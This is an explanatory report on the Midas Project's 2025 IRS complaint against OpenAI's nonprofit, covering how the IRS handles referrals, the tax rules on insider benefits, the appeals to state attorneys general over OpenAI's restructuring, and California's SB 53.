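# Regulatory Complaints as an AI Safety Advocacy Tool: The Midas Project's IRS Filing Against OpenAI

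## What a regulatory complaint is and how the IRS handles one

In July 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit with one employee, asked the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to investigate the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. The filing alleged conflicts of interest and misuse of charitable resources while OpenAI was reorganising its corporate structure.

A regulatory complaint is an outsider's request that a public authority investigate or act against an organisation. It does not start a court case, and the authority does not have to act on it.

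### OpenAI and the Midas Project in mid-2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, OpenAI, Inc., with a federal tax exemption under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. A charity with that status must serve public purposes and may not pass its income or assets to insiders. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, kept control of it, and capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their stake, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment, and any return beyond that belonged to the nonprofit.

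In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside profit. The nonprofit would keep control and receive shares, but the caps would be removed. The plan was still pending when the Midas Project filed its complaint. Before then, other critics had claimed in a petition that OpenAI's nonprofit was breaking tax law. OpenAI (2025) denied this in a letter of 15 May 2025 to California's attorney general and said that the critics' positions echoed those of its competitors.

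Tyler Johnston founded the Midas Project in early 2024 and was still its only employee in August 2025, according to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*. In June 2025, the group and another nonprofit, the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files* (2025), a report of more than 50 pages on OpenAI's restructuring, its chief executive's integrity, its transparency and safety practices, and conflicts of interest. Fortune (2025) said the report questioned some of the company's leaders and its commitment to safety. Johnston had spent about a year collecting public information for it, according to The Verge's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works*. The Midas Project filed its IRS complaint about a month after the report was published.

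The IRS had a role because OpenAI has a charitable parent. The agency's complaint procedure for charities covers only tax-exempt organisations, so an advocacy group cannot use it against an AI company that has no tax-exempt organisation in its structure. The IRS can examine only whether the charity has followed tax law, and has no authority over the safety of AI models.

### Complaints, lawsuits and whistleblower claims

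A complaint is one of several ways to challenge an organisation. These ways differ in who can use them and what they produce.

| Route | Who can use it | Cost | What the filer gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory complaint | Anyone | Usually no fee | At most an acknowledgement |
| Lawsuit | Someone with a legal stake of their own | Court fees and lawyers, often for years | A ruling or a settlement |
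| Public petition or open letter | Anyone | Time spent campaigning | Nothing, unless the target chooses to reply |
| Whistleblower claim to the IRS | Someone with specific information, often an insider | No fee, but possible risk to a career | A decision on a money award |

*Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* is a regulatory complaint because it asks California's attorney general to protect the nonprofit's assets and file suit. The word "petition" can also mean a document that collects signatures, so the title alone is not enough to tell which kind of document it is.

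The IRS offers whistleblowers better terms than ordinary complainants. They can receive up to 30% of the money it collects using their information. It also handles their claims separately and gives priority to those that have examination potential and more than $2 million in dispute. The Midas Project was working from public records, which put it in a weaker position than an insider. TIGTA's *Obstacles Exist in Detecting Noncompliance of Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2021), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, uses the US college admissions scandal to show what insiders add. The charity in that scheme had filed returns with nothing unusual in them, and investigators found the fraud only through a whistleblower's evidence. But the audit also notes that some abuses show up only when someone compares the records of several people and companies that look unrelated. A researcher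 can do that from public documents.

Outsiders turn to complaints partly because they usually cannot sue. A charity has no owners, and its beneficiaries are the public or some broad part of it, so state law leaves it mainly to the attorney general to enforce the charity's duties. Directors can generally sue too, as can some people with a special interest in the charity, but disapproving of how it spends its money does not give someone the right to sue. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, was suing OpenAI in 2025, but over his own dealings with it.

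A group that wants the IRS to act is just as unlikely to succeed in federal court, because a plaintiff there must have standing: a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court could remedy. In *Simon v. Eastern Kentucky Welfare Rights Organization* (1976), the Supreme Court held that poor patients lacked standing to challenge a tax ruling that let hospitals keep charitable status while giving little free care. In *Allen v. Wright* (1984), it held the same for parents of Black schoolchildren who wanted the IRS to deny exemptions to private schools that discriminated by race. A watchdog group with a general interest in AI safety therefore has very little prospect of forcing an audit through the courts.

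### From Form 13909 to a possible sanction

The IRS calls a complaint about an exempt organisation a referral. The standard form in July 2025 was Form 13909, the IRS's *Tax-Exempt Organization Complaint (Referral)* (2023). It has sections for the organisation, the alleged violation, the submitter and any supporting documents. Submitters could send the form by post or email, or write a letter instead. The IRS estimated in its 2023 *Supporting Statement* that filing takes 0.8 hours on average and has no other cost to the filer. In February 2026 the IRS (2026) opened SubmitATip, an online page that brings together its reporting forms.

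The IRS's *4.70.6 Classification and Case Assignment (C&CA) Procedures* (2026), part of the agency's internal manual, sets out what happens next. This version took effect in April 2026, nine months after the Midas Project's filing, but its listed changes from the 2022 version are small: new rules on acknowledgement letters, a new postal address and the end of fax submissions.

A triage team first reviews each referral. If the team sees no potential for an examination (the IRS's word for an audit of an exempt organisation), it logs the referral and closes it. Cases with strong signs of fraud or illegal transactions go for immediate assignment to examiners. Most others with some potential go to a classifier, who decides whether a return deserves attention, on which issues, and whether an examination or something lighter is appropriate. Evidence counts heavily at this stage. Under the manual,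 for example, the classifier should not pass a complaint about a charity's political campaigning to the specialist committee on politics if the attached documents do not support the charge. If examiners are already examining the same organisation's return for another year, the classifier sends them the new documents and closes the referral.

The IRS's standard for how strong a case must be is less clear than it once was. An IRS fact sheet (2008) said that agents applied a "reasonable belief" test to every referral, which required that the facts, fairly considered alongside other reliable information, suggest the allegations might be true. *IRS Examination Selection*, a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, says that by 2015 the test applied only to referrals that went before a committee, and that a single classifier decided ordinary referrals without specific criteria. The 2026 manual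 includes the test only in its rules for political activity. Whether an allegation of self-dealing, such as the Midas Project's, is strong enough depends largely on a classifier's professional judgement.

Selection does not guarantee an examination either. Selected cases wait on what the IRS calls a virtual shelf until a field group with available staff requests more cases. Managers can still drop a case after that. GAO counted 1,858 exempt-organisation returns they dismissed in fiscal year 2014, 37% of them because the legal time limit for assessing tax was about to expire. A complainant cannot use the White House to speed up the process, because section 7217 of the tax code bars the executive branch from influencing examinations.

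If an examination does go ahead, the examiner interviews the organisation and asks for its books and records. It can end in several ways:

- no change
- a written advisory, which leaves the exemption in place but warns that some activity could endanger it if it continues or grows
- additional tax or penalties, including excise taxes on insiders who took an excessive benefit
- revocation of the exemption, after which donors to a charity can no longer deduct their gifts

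None of these would let the IRS block a corporate restructuring. State attorneys general can ask a court to block one, which is one reason OpenAI's critics also wrote to them.

### Why the complainant does not learn the result

Section 6103 of the tax code (26 U.S.C. 6103) makes tax returns and related information confidential, including whether an examination exists. The IRS said in 2008 that it could not tell a complainant whether it had opened an examination or how one had ended. The rule protects charities as well as ordinary taxpayers, although a separate provision makes a charity's annual return public.

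It is unclear whether the IRS will acknowledge a complaint. Under the April 2026 manual, staff should send an acknowledgement letter to anyone who gives a name and a US address, but according to the IRS's current complaints page, submitters will get neither a letter nor any later update. The manual also allows staff to stop acknowledging referrals about an organisation for up to nine months once more than ten arrive within ten business days, so people who complain as part of an organised campaign may be even less likely to get a letter.

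Section 6103 restricts officials from disclosing taxpayer information, but a complainant can publish the complaint and the organisation can disclose an examination. Otherwise, the public can expect to learn only of a revocation, because donors need to know which charities have lost their status. A complaint that the IRS dismissed on the first day looks the same from outside as one that led to a long examination and a written warning. Silence since July 2025 is therefore no evidence either way about what the IRS did with the Midas Project's filing.

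### How many complaints lead to an examination

The most complete official figures are more than a decade old. GAO found that the IRS handled 10,034 referrals about exempt organisations in fiscal year 2014, including some that had arrived in earlier years. Staff selected 1,144 for potential examination, about 18% of those that got a decision, and decided against 5,176. Another 1,442 were duplicates, and 2,272 were still waiting at the end of the year. At the time of GAO's report, five staff classifiers were sorting the incoming complaints.

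The IRS selected a smaller share of referrals about churches and high-profile organisations, about 6% (27 selected and 444 rejected). A referral about a charity in the news, such as OpenAI's, would have belonged in that group. The comparison is weak, though, because the IRS database did not separate famous charities from churches, which have special legal protection against examination.

Later figures cover only closed examinations and their outcomes. In fiscal year 2014, the IRS closed 1,630 examinations that began with referrals, including related returns that examiners added along the way. TIGTA counted 962 on a similar basis for 2018 and 566 for 2019, when a government shutdown and computer problems slowed the work. About 2% of all exempt-organisation examinations in 2019 ended in revocation, and examiners never examined about 20% of the returns selected for examination. Combined with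 the 2014 selection rate, these rates suggest, very roughly, that about one referral in seven leads to an examination and about three in a thousand lead to a revocation. These estimates indicate only the order of magnitude, because they mix different years and treat a referral about a small charity the same as one about OpenAI.

Examinations that begin with referrals seem more likely than others to uncover serious cases, at least in some years. In 2018 they made up 20% of closed examinations but 40% of revocations. They were also slightly more likely than others to end with no change that year, at 18% against 15%. In 2019 their shares of closed examinations and revocations were almost equal, at 15% and 16%.

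The IRS division that handles these complaints still receives more than 10,000 referrals a year, according to its *Fiscal Year 2024 Accomplishments Letter*, but that total includes referrals about pension plans, tribal governments and municipal bonds. At the time, staff read each referral manually. The division had tested two machine-learning models, one to filter out unusable referrals and one to rank the rest by risk, and expected to start using them in fiscal year 2025.

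Staffing rose sharply and then fell. TIGTA's *Statistical Trends of the Tax Exempt and Government Entities Division* (2026) reports that the exempt-organisations unit, which oversees about 1.9 million organisations, grew from 550 people in fiscal year 2021 to 868 in 2025. The 2025 figure includes people who had agreed to leave under federal separation programmes. Across the whole division, 723 people, about 32% of the workforce, left under these programmes between January 2025 and January 2026. In October 2025, three months after the Midas Project's filing, a government shutdown also closed most of the IRS for 24 business days.

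Enforcement had weakened before those losses took full effect. The unit completed 15% fewer examinations in fiscal year 2025 than in 2021, and revocations after an examination fell from 94 to 44. TIGTA gives no count of referrals for those years, so the chances of success for a complaint filed in July 2025 are unknown.

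## What the Midas Project alleged, tested against tax law

The Midas Project filed its complaint on 10 July 2025, and the New York Post broke the story. The complaint mainly targeted Sam Altman, who was both OpenAI's chief executive and a member of the nonprofit's board. *OpenAI Faces IRS Scrutiny Over Sam Altman’s Alleged Tax Law Violations* (Singh, 2025) reports that the group argued Altman was on both sides of a restructuring that could bring him shares worth billions. The group also objected to his investments in OpenAI's business partners, to other directors' business interests, and to grants that it said subsidised OpenAI's customers. According to *OpenAI Faces IRS Heat* (The Shib Daily, 2025), the group accused OpenAI of abandoning important nonprofit safeguards.

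According to Singh, OpenAI said that Altman had no direct stake in the company, and it declined to comment further. It had said earlier that it had made no decision about equity for its leaders.

### What tax law forbids

Most of these allegations describe conflicts of interest, in which someone who owes a duty to a charity also stands to gain from its decisions. Federal tax law has three overlapping rules that ban certain benefits that can result from such conflicts, but it does not ban the conflicts themselves.

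| Rule | Who receives the benefit | What the IRS would have to show | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private inurement | An insider, such as a director or officer | Charity income or assets went to the insider beyond fair payment for work or goods | Loss of exemption |
| Private benefit | Anyone | The advantage was more than incidental to the charity's public purpose | Loss of exemption |
| Excess benefit transaction (section 4958) | Anyone with substantial influence over the charity in the past five years, their family, or a company they control by more than 35% | The charity gave more than it got in return | Tax on the recipient |

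In principle, the law prohibits any amount of private inurement, but reasonable pay and fair prices do not count as inurement. The rule against private benefit also covers benefits to outsiders. In *American Campaign Academy v. Commissioner* (1989), the Tax Court upheld the IRS's refusal to exempt a school for political campaign workers because it mainly served the Republican Party, even though no insider had profited.

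Congress added section 4958 in 1996 to give the IRS a penalty less severe than revoking a group's tax exemption. The section covers public charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit counts as one. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 shows $7.7 million in public gifts over five years, about 87% of the nonprofit's support and far above the one-third that the public support test requires. If the nonprofit were a private foundation, a stricter rule would bar most deals with insiders, even at a fair price.

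OpenAI does its business through subsidiaries, and under the section 4958 regulations, a benefit from a company that a charity controls counts as coming from the charity. For a corporation, control means owning more than half of the stock by vote or value. The nonprofit's stake after the October 2025 restructuring was about 26%, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), but the nonprofit also chooses the company's directors. Lawyers could argue either way about whether that power amounts to a majority by vote.

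### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a director of a public charity owns a software company and sells the charity shares in it worth $7 million.

| | Fair price | Inflated price, director repays | Inflated price, director does not repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity pays | $7 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Excess benefit | none | $3 million | $3 million |
| First tax on the director (25%) | none | $750,000 | $750,000 |
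| Repayment to the charity | none | $3 million plus interest | none |
| Second tax on the director (200%) | none | none | $6 million |

The director has the same conflict of interest in all three cases but owes tax only when the price is too high. Other managers who knowingly approved the inflated price can owe 10% of the excess, up to $20,000 in total for the transaction.

If charity directors with no conflict of interest approve the deal in advance, rely on data about comparable prices and record their reasons at the time, the law presumes that the price is fair, and the IRS has to produce evidence to the contrary.

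The calculation is harder if the director owns only 10% of the software company and the charity buys new shares from the company itself. The company then falls below the 35% line, and the IRS would have to work out how much of the overpayment reached the director by raising the value of existing shares. The size of Altman's stake in each OpenAI partner matters for the same reason.

### Altman's dual role and possible equity

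Nobody disputes Altman's dual role. On the 2024 return, OpenAI listed him as the nonprofit's director, president and chief executive, working five hours a week there and another 35 at related organisations. Those organisations paid him $65,638, plus $48,036 in other compensation. That is very little for the head of a company investors valued at $300 billion by mid-2025.

A large grant of shares to Altman could have counted as excessive pay, but the IRS would have had to show that it was worth more than his work. The test under the regulations is what similar organisations, including for-profit ones, pay for similar services. Chief executives of large technology companies sometimes receive enormous share awards, so a grant worth billions would not automatically have been excessive. The IRS would also have looked at whether Altman took part in the decision to award the shares.

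There is no public evidence that Altman received such a grant. He has repeatedly said that he has no direct stake in OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that he confirmed in court in May 2026 that he had an indirect interest through the startup investor Y Combinator. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) reported that he was still explaining his lack of equity in October 2026. The complaint's most prominent allegation was therefore about a grant that might be made. Section 4958 taxes completed transactions, so on the known facts this allegation does not establish a violation.

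Other insiders did receive equity. OpenAI reported that three people on its 2024 list of current and former leaders held profits interests in a related organisation, but did not name them in its explanation. A profits interest is a right to share in future growth, and these interests had a liquidation value of zero when OpenAI granted them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and a director of the nonprofit until November 2023, disclosed a stake worth nearly $30 billion during the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. Section 4958's five-year rule still covers Brockman, but the stake's present value does not show that it was excessive pay when OpenAI awarded it.

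### Altman's investments in OpenAI's partners

The Shib Daily named three of the companies in this part of the complaint: the nuclear fusion developer Helion, the life-extension company Retro Biosciences, and the payment processor Stripe. Singh added Reddit and the chipmaker Rain AI.

To show that any of these investments led to a tax violation, the IRS would need the terms of a deal, the fair value of what each side gave, and Altman's share of any excess. An investment in a partner that deals with OpenAI on ordinary terms is only a conflict of interest. OpenAI has sometimes handled such conflicts as the law encourages. When it announced a data agreement with Reddit in May 2024, it disclosed that Altman was a Reddit shareholder and said that its chief operating officer had led the deal and its independent directors had approved it.

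The most specific later evidence is about Helion. On 8 May 2026 James Comer (2026), the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman that the committee was investigating whether companies use charitable money to inflate the value of startups in which their executives hold interests. Comer cited a Wall Street Journal report that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, in which Altman had personally invested $375 million in 2021. The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous value. Some OpenAI employees reportedly avoided an internal channel about the investment because they feared their messages might end up in court.

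In the worked example, whether there was an excess benefit depends on Helion's valuation. If Helion's earlier valuation was still right, OpenAI would have paid $500 million for shares worth roughly $80 million, and the value of Altman's existing shares would have risen. If Helion had made enough progress to justify the new price, there would have been no excess benefit. But the letter describes a proposal, and the tax could not apply unless OpenAI carried it out.

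Comer asked for a briefing and for documents going back to 2015 on OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies and the audit committee that reviews conflicts, all by 22 May 2026. OpenAI had already reported on its 2024 return that directors and officers complete a disclosure form each year and that the audit committee oversees the policy. That account does not show how the committee handled any particular deal.

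Comer's letter supports the Midas Project's view that Altman's investments deserved scrutiny, but it is not evidence that the complaint prompted the inquiry. Comer relied on press reports and disclosures from Musk's lawsuit, and did not mention the complaint or the IRS. Musk lost that case, according to *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (Grinstein, 2026).

### The other directors' businesses

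The complaint also named three other directors. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, co-founded Sierra, which Singh described as reselling OpenAI's models to businesses. Adam D'Angelo runs the question-and-answer site Quora, an OpenAI customer. Adebayo Ogunlesi leads Global Infrastructure Partners, an investment firm that operates data centres and could profit from the growth in AI computing.

For Taylor and D'Angelo, the test is whether their companies got better terms than comparable customers. A discount that OpenAI gave because of a board connection could be an excess benefit, but sales at ordinary prices would not be. The allegation about Ogunlesi is weaker because every owner of data centres can gain from rising demand for AI. The IRS would have to identify something of value that OpenAI gave to him or the firm.

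On its 2024 return, OpenAI answered "No" when asked about business transactions between the nonprofit and its directors or companies they control. It also denied any excess benefit transaction in 2024 and any unreported one in earlier years. It counted eight of its nine directors as independent. Altman signed the return under penalty of perjury on 17 November 2025, four months after the complaint.

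These answers give OpenAI only limited support. The question about business transactions concerns the nonprofit itself, while customers such as Quora deal with its subsidiaries. Ogunlesi joined the board in January 2025, so the 2024 return could not cover him. The denial of excess benefits is broader, but it is OpenAI's own judgement, not an IRS finding.

### Grants tied to OpenAI's products

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI used nonprofit grants to subsidise customers of its commercial business. Its main example was NextGenAI, a $50 million programme that OpenAI announced in March 2025. The programme offers universities and hospitals research grants, computing funds and access to OpenAI's models. According to Singh, the group claimed that recipients had to use OpenAI's tools.

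The relevant rule is the limit on private benefit. Medical and academic research is a normal charitable purpose, and a supplier can gain some business from it without endangering a charity's exemption. The Midas Project's case would be stronger if the nonprofit had paid for credits that recipients could spend only with OpenAI, because the money would return to the company as sales. If the company gave away the credits, charity law would mostly not apply, because a business may offer free products to attract customers.

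The tax returns suggest that the nonprofit did not pay for most of NextGenAI. In 2024, before the programme began, the nonprofit made $7.6 million in grants, all in cash. About $4.9 million was for "superalignment" research, on how to control AI systems more capable than people. A $100,000 grant to Khan Academy, little more than 1% of the total, is closer to what the complaint described. It was for Khanmigo, a tutoring program that runs on OpenAI's models.

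The nonprofit gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, according to a New York Times report that Slashdot quoted. The People-First AI Fund, a separate programme from NextGenAI, accounts for almost all of that, since the nonprofit announced in December 2025 that the fund would give $40.5 million to 208 organisations. This allegation therefore looks weak under tax law, unless the nonprofit supported NextGenAI in some other way.

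### Safeguards described to the IRS

Finally, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had dropped protections it had earlier described to the IRS. OpenAI had also published some protections when it set up its for-profit arm in 2019. These allowed only a minority of directors to hold financial stakes in the business at one time, and only directors without stakes to vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

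Changing such a rule does not by itself break tax law. The IRS grants an exemption based on the facts a charity gives it, and the charity can rely on that decision as long as its character, purposes and methods do not change substantially. The IRS would therefore have to show a substantial change, and then that the nonprofit, as it now operates, fails one of the tests for exemption.

Control is particularly important here. In *Redlands Surgical Services v. Commissioner* (1999), the Tax Court upheld the denial of exemption to a nonprofit that ran a surgery centre with for-profit partners, because the nonprofit lacked the power to put charitable aims first. On its 2024 return, OpenAI answered "Yes" to a question about following a written policy on joint ventures, but then explained that it had no such policy for its subsidiaries. It said it had protected its exemption in other ways, including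 by keeping control of the subsidiaries and requiring them to put charitable purposes ahead of maximising profit. The mismatch is awkward, but the tax code does not require a written policy.

OpenAI's removal of the caps on investors' returns could also have benefited investors at the charity's expense, if the nonprofit gave up its right to the returns above the caps for too little. Taylor told Fortune (2024) that in any restructuring the nonprofit would receive "full value for its current stake". At the end of 2025 the nonprofit held about $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). To judge whether that was full value, the IRS would need to estimate what the returns above the caps would have been worth, which depends on how profitable OpenAI becomes.

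### Whether the IRS could protect the nonprofit's control

The Midas Project wanted the nonprofit to keep real control over OpenAI, but revoking the nonprofit's tax exemption would not achieve that. The nonprofit would continue to exist, state law would still require it to use its assets for charitable purposes, and its voting rights would stay the same. It would lose little in donations, since it received only $4,433 in gifts in 2024. The main cost would be corporate income tax, paid by the charity that the complaint was meant to protect. If the nonprofit sold $10 billion of shares that had cost it almost nothing, it would owe about $2.1 billion at the current 21% rate.

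Taxing insiders is a better remedy for misuse of money, because they pay the tax themselves and have to return the excess they received to the charity. But it gives the nonprofit no additional power over the company, and it is hard to apply to a restructuring, as *Caracci v. Commissioner* shows. In 1995 a Mississippi family converted its nonprofit home-health agencies into for-profit companies that it owned. The IRS tried to revoke the agencies' exemption and sought more than $250 million in excise taxes. In 2002 the Tax Court rejected the revocation and upheld much smaller taxes, after finding that the family had received about $5 million too much. An appeals court overturned those taxes in 2006 because it rejected the valuation behind them.

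The threat of revocation can change who runs a charity. In 1999 the IRS threatened to revoke the tax exemption of the Bishop Estate, a wealthy charitable trust in Hawaii, unless its trustees left. A state judge soon put interim trustees in charge. But the IRS needed the state court to make the change, and Hawaii's attorney general was already trying to remove the trustees.

OpenAI's structure since October 2025 also limits what tax enforcement could do. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the nonprofit controls the company's board through a special class of shares (Class N) and would keep that control even if it sold its equity. The remaining concern is whether the nonprofit's directors would use that control against the company's commercial interests. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which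 critics published in October 2026, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Revoking the nonprofit's tax exemption or imposing an excise tax would not separate the two boards.

### The known outcome

By early December 2026, the IRS had announced no action in response to the complaint, and the nonprofit was still filing returns as a public charity. IRS examinations are confidential, so the lack of an announcement does not show what the agency did with the complaint. Charity Navigator's *Openai Inc* page warns of an investigation, but the warning refers to California's inquiry into the restructuring.

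The IRS still has time to act. It generally has three years from the filing of a charity's return to tax an excess benefit, and six if the charity did not disclose the transaction. The three-year limit runs until about November 2028 for transactions in 2024, and until about the end of 2029 for the October 2025 restructuring.

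## Appeals to state attorneys general: charitable assets and safety promises

OpenAI's critics also wrote to the attorneys general of California, where the company is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. Unlike the IRS, these officials can ask a court to block a restructuring. Since January 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has been able to enforce SB 53, a state law on AI safety. Critics can therefore accuse OpenAI of breaking its published safety promises as well as misusing charitable assets.

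### The charitable trust duty

A charity must use assets given or held for a charitable purpose only for that purpose. In *Pacific Home v. Los Angeles County* (1953), California's Supreme Court applied this duty to everything a charitable corporation owns, as if a donor had written the restriction into each gift. If the charity dissolves, its assets must go to another charity with the same or similar purposes.

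OpenAI's critics took their model from health care in the 1990s. When Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, moved its assets to a for-profit subsidiary, the state required it to give more than $3.2 billion to health foundations.

An attorney general can also grant a private party relator status, which lets that party sue in the state's name. Bonta's office refused Elon Musk's application for this status in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the office also said that questions about the nonprofit's federal tax exemption were for the IRS. Critics who wanted action on charitable assets and on tax therefore had to approach both the attorney general and the IRS.

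### Public Citizen's letter

On 9 January 2024 Public Citizen (2024), a consumer advocacy group, wrote to Bonta that OpenAI's business might have taken control of the nonprofit that was supposed to control it. The letter's main evidence was Sam Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023. The nonprofit's board said it removed Altman as chief executive because he had not been consistently candid. Investors pressed for his return, Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's staff, and employees with a pending share sale threatened to resign. Altman returned within days, and the directors who had reportedly voted against him left.

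Public Citizen asked Bonta to investigate and, if the evidence supported it, to seek the nonprofit's dissolution. California law allows dissolution when a charity fails to carry out its purposes. The group acknowledged that OpenAI's structure was not completely clear. Investors and employees were able to defeat an important board decision, but that is limited evidence that they controlled the charity's work in general.

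Public Citizen also argued that the nonprofit's interest in the business was worth far more than its accounts suggested. The nonprofit had reported about $18.5 million in assets, while an employee share sale valued the company at $86 billion. Buyers usually pay extra for control of a company, and Public Citizen wanted that premium calculated on the value of the whole business, regardless of the nonprofit's share. A 20% premium, for example, would have been $17.2 billion. The group also wanted the nonprofit compensated for its right to profits above the investors' caps. It sent four more letters by the end of 2024.

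### The coalition's petition and OpenAI's reply

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. A coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations responded on 9 April 2025 with the *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which the San Francisco Foundation hosts on its website.

The coalition's case depended mainly on the nonprofit's control of the for-profit business. In 2019 OpenAI had moved staff, research and computing resources from the nonprofit to its new for-profit arm. The coalition accepted that the transfer was technically lawful, because the nonprofit's board controlled the new business. But it argued that the board had been unable to exercise that control in November 2023, and that the new plan would remove it altogether. The coalition also objected that OpenAI had dropped a commitment to open-source research from the nonprofit's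 stated purpose. In its view, OpenAI could not use earlier donations, or products developed with them, for the new purpose.

The coalition asked Bonta to investigate and sue. It wanted a court to halt the restructuring, establish the full value of the charitable assets and transfer them to one or more independent nonprofits.

OpenAI's lawyers replied on 15 May 2025, ten days after the company dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. They told Bonta that the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the company's directors, could remove them at any time, and could veto a sale or a change of mission. They also defended the 2019 transfer, writing that the nonprofit had not diverted any assets because it had received equity in return, at a fair value based on an independent valuation.

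The lawyers rejected the comparison with Blue Cross because OpenAI's nonprofit was not converting into a business, and because the health-care cases relied on a statute about health facilities. They said the petition's other precedents were also different, since those involved fraudulent telemarketing and members who took a charity's assets without paying.

The reply dealt with the coalition's most urgent objection, but only because OpenAI had changed its plan. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, an article in the Substack Obsolete, pointed out that the petition had accurately described the plan OpenAI was proposing in April. The reply gave no figures from the 2019 valuation, so it did not show that the exchange was fair.

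The new plan still changed the directors' legal duties. The old operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the mission against other interests. The nonprofit could dismiss a director who neglected the mission, but directors would have a weaker legal duty to pursue it. Not for Private Gain, a separate group of critics, wanted the company's charter to put the mission ahead of profit.

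### The October 2025 terms

Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, were reviewing the restructuring when they sent OpenAI a joint warning on 5 September 2025. They cited a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide, both after extensive use of ChatGPT, and wrote that OpenAI and its industry were "not where they need to be" on safety.

On 11 September OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would receive a stake worth $100 billion. The next day, in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, Public Citizen urged both officials to reject the plan. If they allowed it, the group wanted the payment to go to independent charities. It also argued that $100 billion might be too little, because the nonprofit should receive at least as much as the company gained in value from removing the profit caps. For example, if OpenAI was worth $500 billion without the caps and would have been worth $350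 billion with them, the minimum payment would be $150 billion.

Bonta's tone was warmer by 23 September. He said he was "encouraged" by a recent talk with Altman and by OpenAI's response to concerns about children's safety, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

Both states let the restructuring proceed on 28 October 2025. Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and Bonta's office made a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. The main terms were:

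- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit can require safeguards or stop the release of a model.
- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's.
- OpenAI gives the attorneys general advance notice of significant governance changes.
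- OpenAI stays in California, a commitment it made to Bonta.

The complainants had asked for much more.

| Request | Who made it | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dissolve the nonprofit | Public Citizen | The nonprofit continued |
| Halt the restructuring while the state dealt with misuse of assets | The coalition | The restructuring went ahead |
| Secure full value for the nonprofit's assets | Public Citizen and the coalition | About 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion, plus rights to more shares |
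| Move the assets to independent charities | Public Citizen and the coalition | OpenAI's nonprofit kept them |
| Put the mission ahead of profit | Not for Private Gain | Only on safety and security |

The terms gave the nonprofit stronger safety powers than OpenAI had described in its May letter, but the two boards still had largely the same members. According to a press release from the Economic Security Project, a coalition of critics later wrote to Bonta asking for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public, and for a check on whether OpenAI was keeping its commitments in the memorandum.

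Shortly after a jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in 2026 because he had filed it too late, a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI sent Bonta another request. The coalition asked him to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chipmaker Cerebras and whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office, according to The Sacramento Bee (2026).

### What SB 53 requires

The charitable trust duty applies to OpenAI only because of its nonprofit. SB 53 covers AI developers, whatever their legal structure, that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

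These companies must publish and follow a framework for preventing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and may not make misleading statements about their compliance.

SB 53 mostly lets developers decide what their frameworks contain, so a company that promises strict safeguards takes on stricter duties than a competitor that promises little. A developer can change its framework, but it must publish any material change and the reason for it within 30 days.

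Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Whistleblowers can sue over retaliation, but an advocacy group that finds a broken promise has to persuade the attorney general to act.

Outsiders also have limited evidence, because the bill exempts incident reports and companies' assessments of catastrophic risk from California's public records law. A watchdog can still compare a company's published framework with its safety report for a new model, as the Midas Project did in February 2026.

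Bonta's office had been preparing to enforce the new AI laws. It planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Cease, Weaver and colleagues in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (2025). Their law firm, Jenner & Block, was one of two that had signed OpenAI's reply to the coalition.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI uses to classify risks before a release. A "high" rating means a model could help cause significant cyber harm, especially if people automated its use or deployed it at scale.

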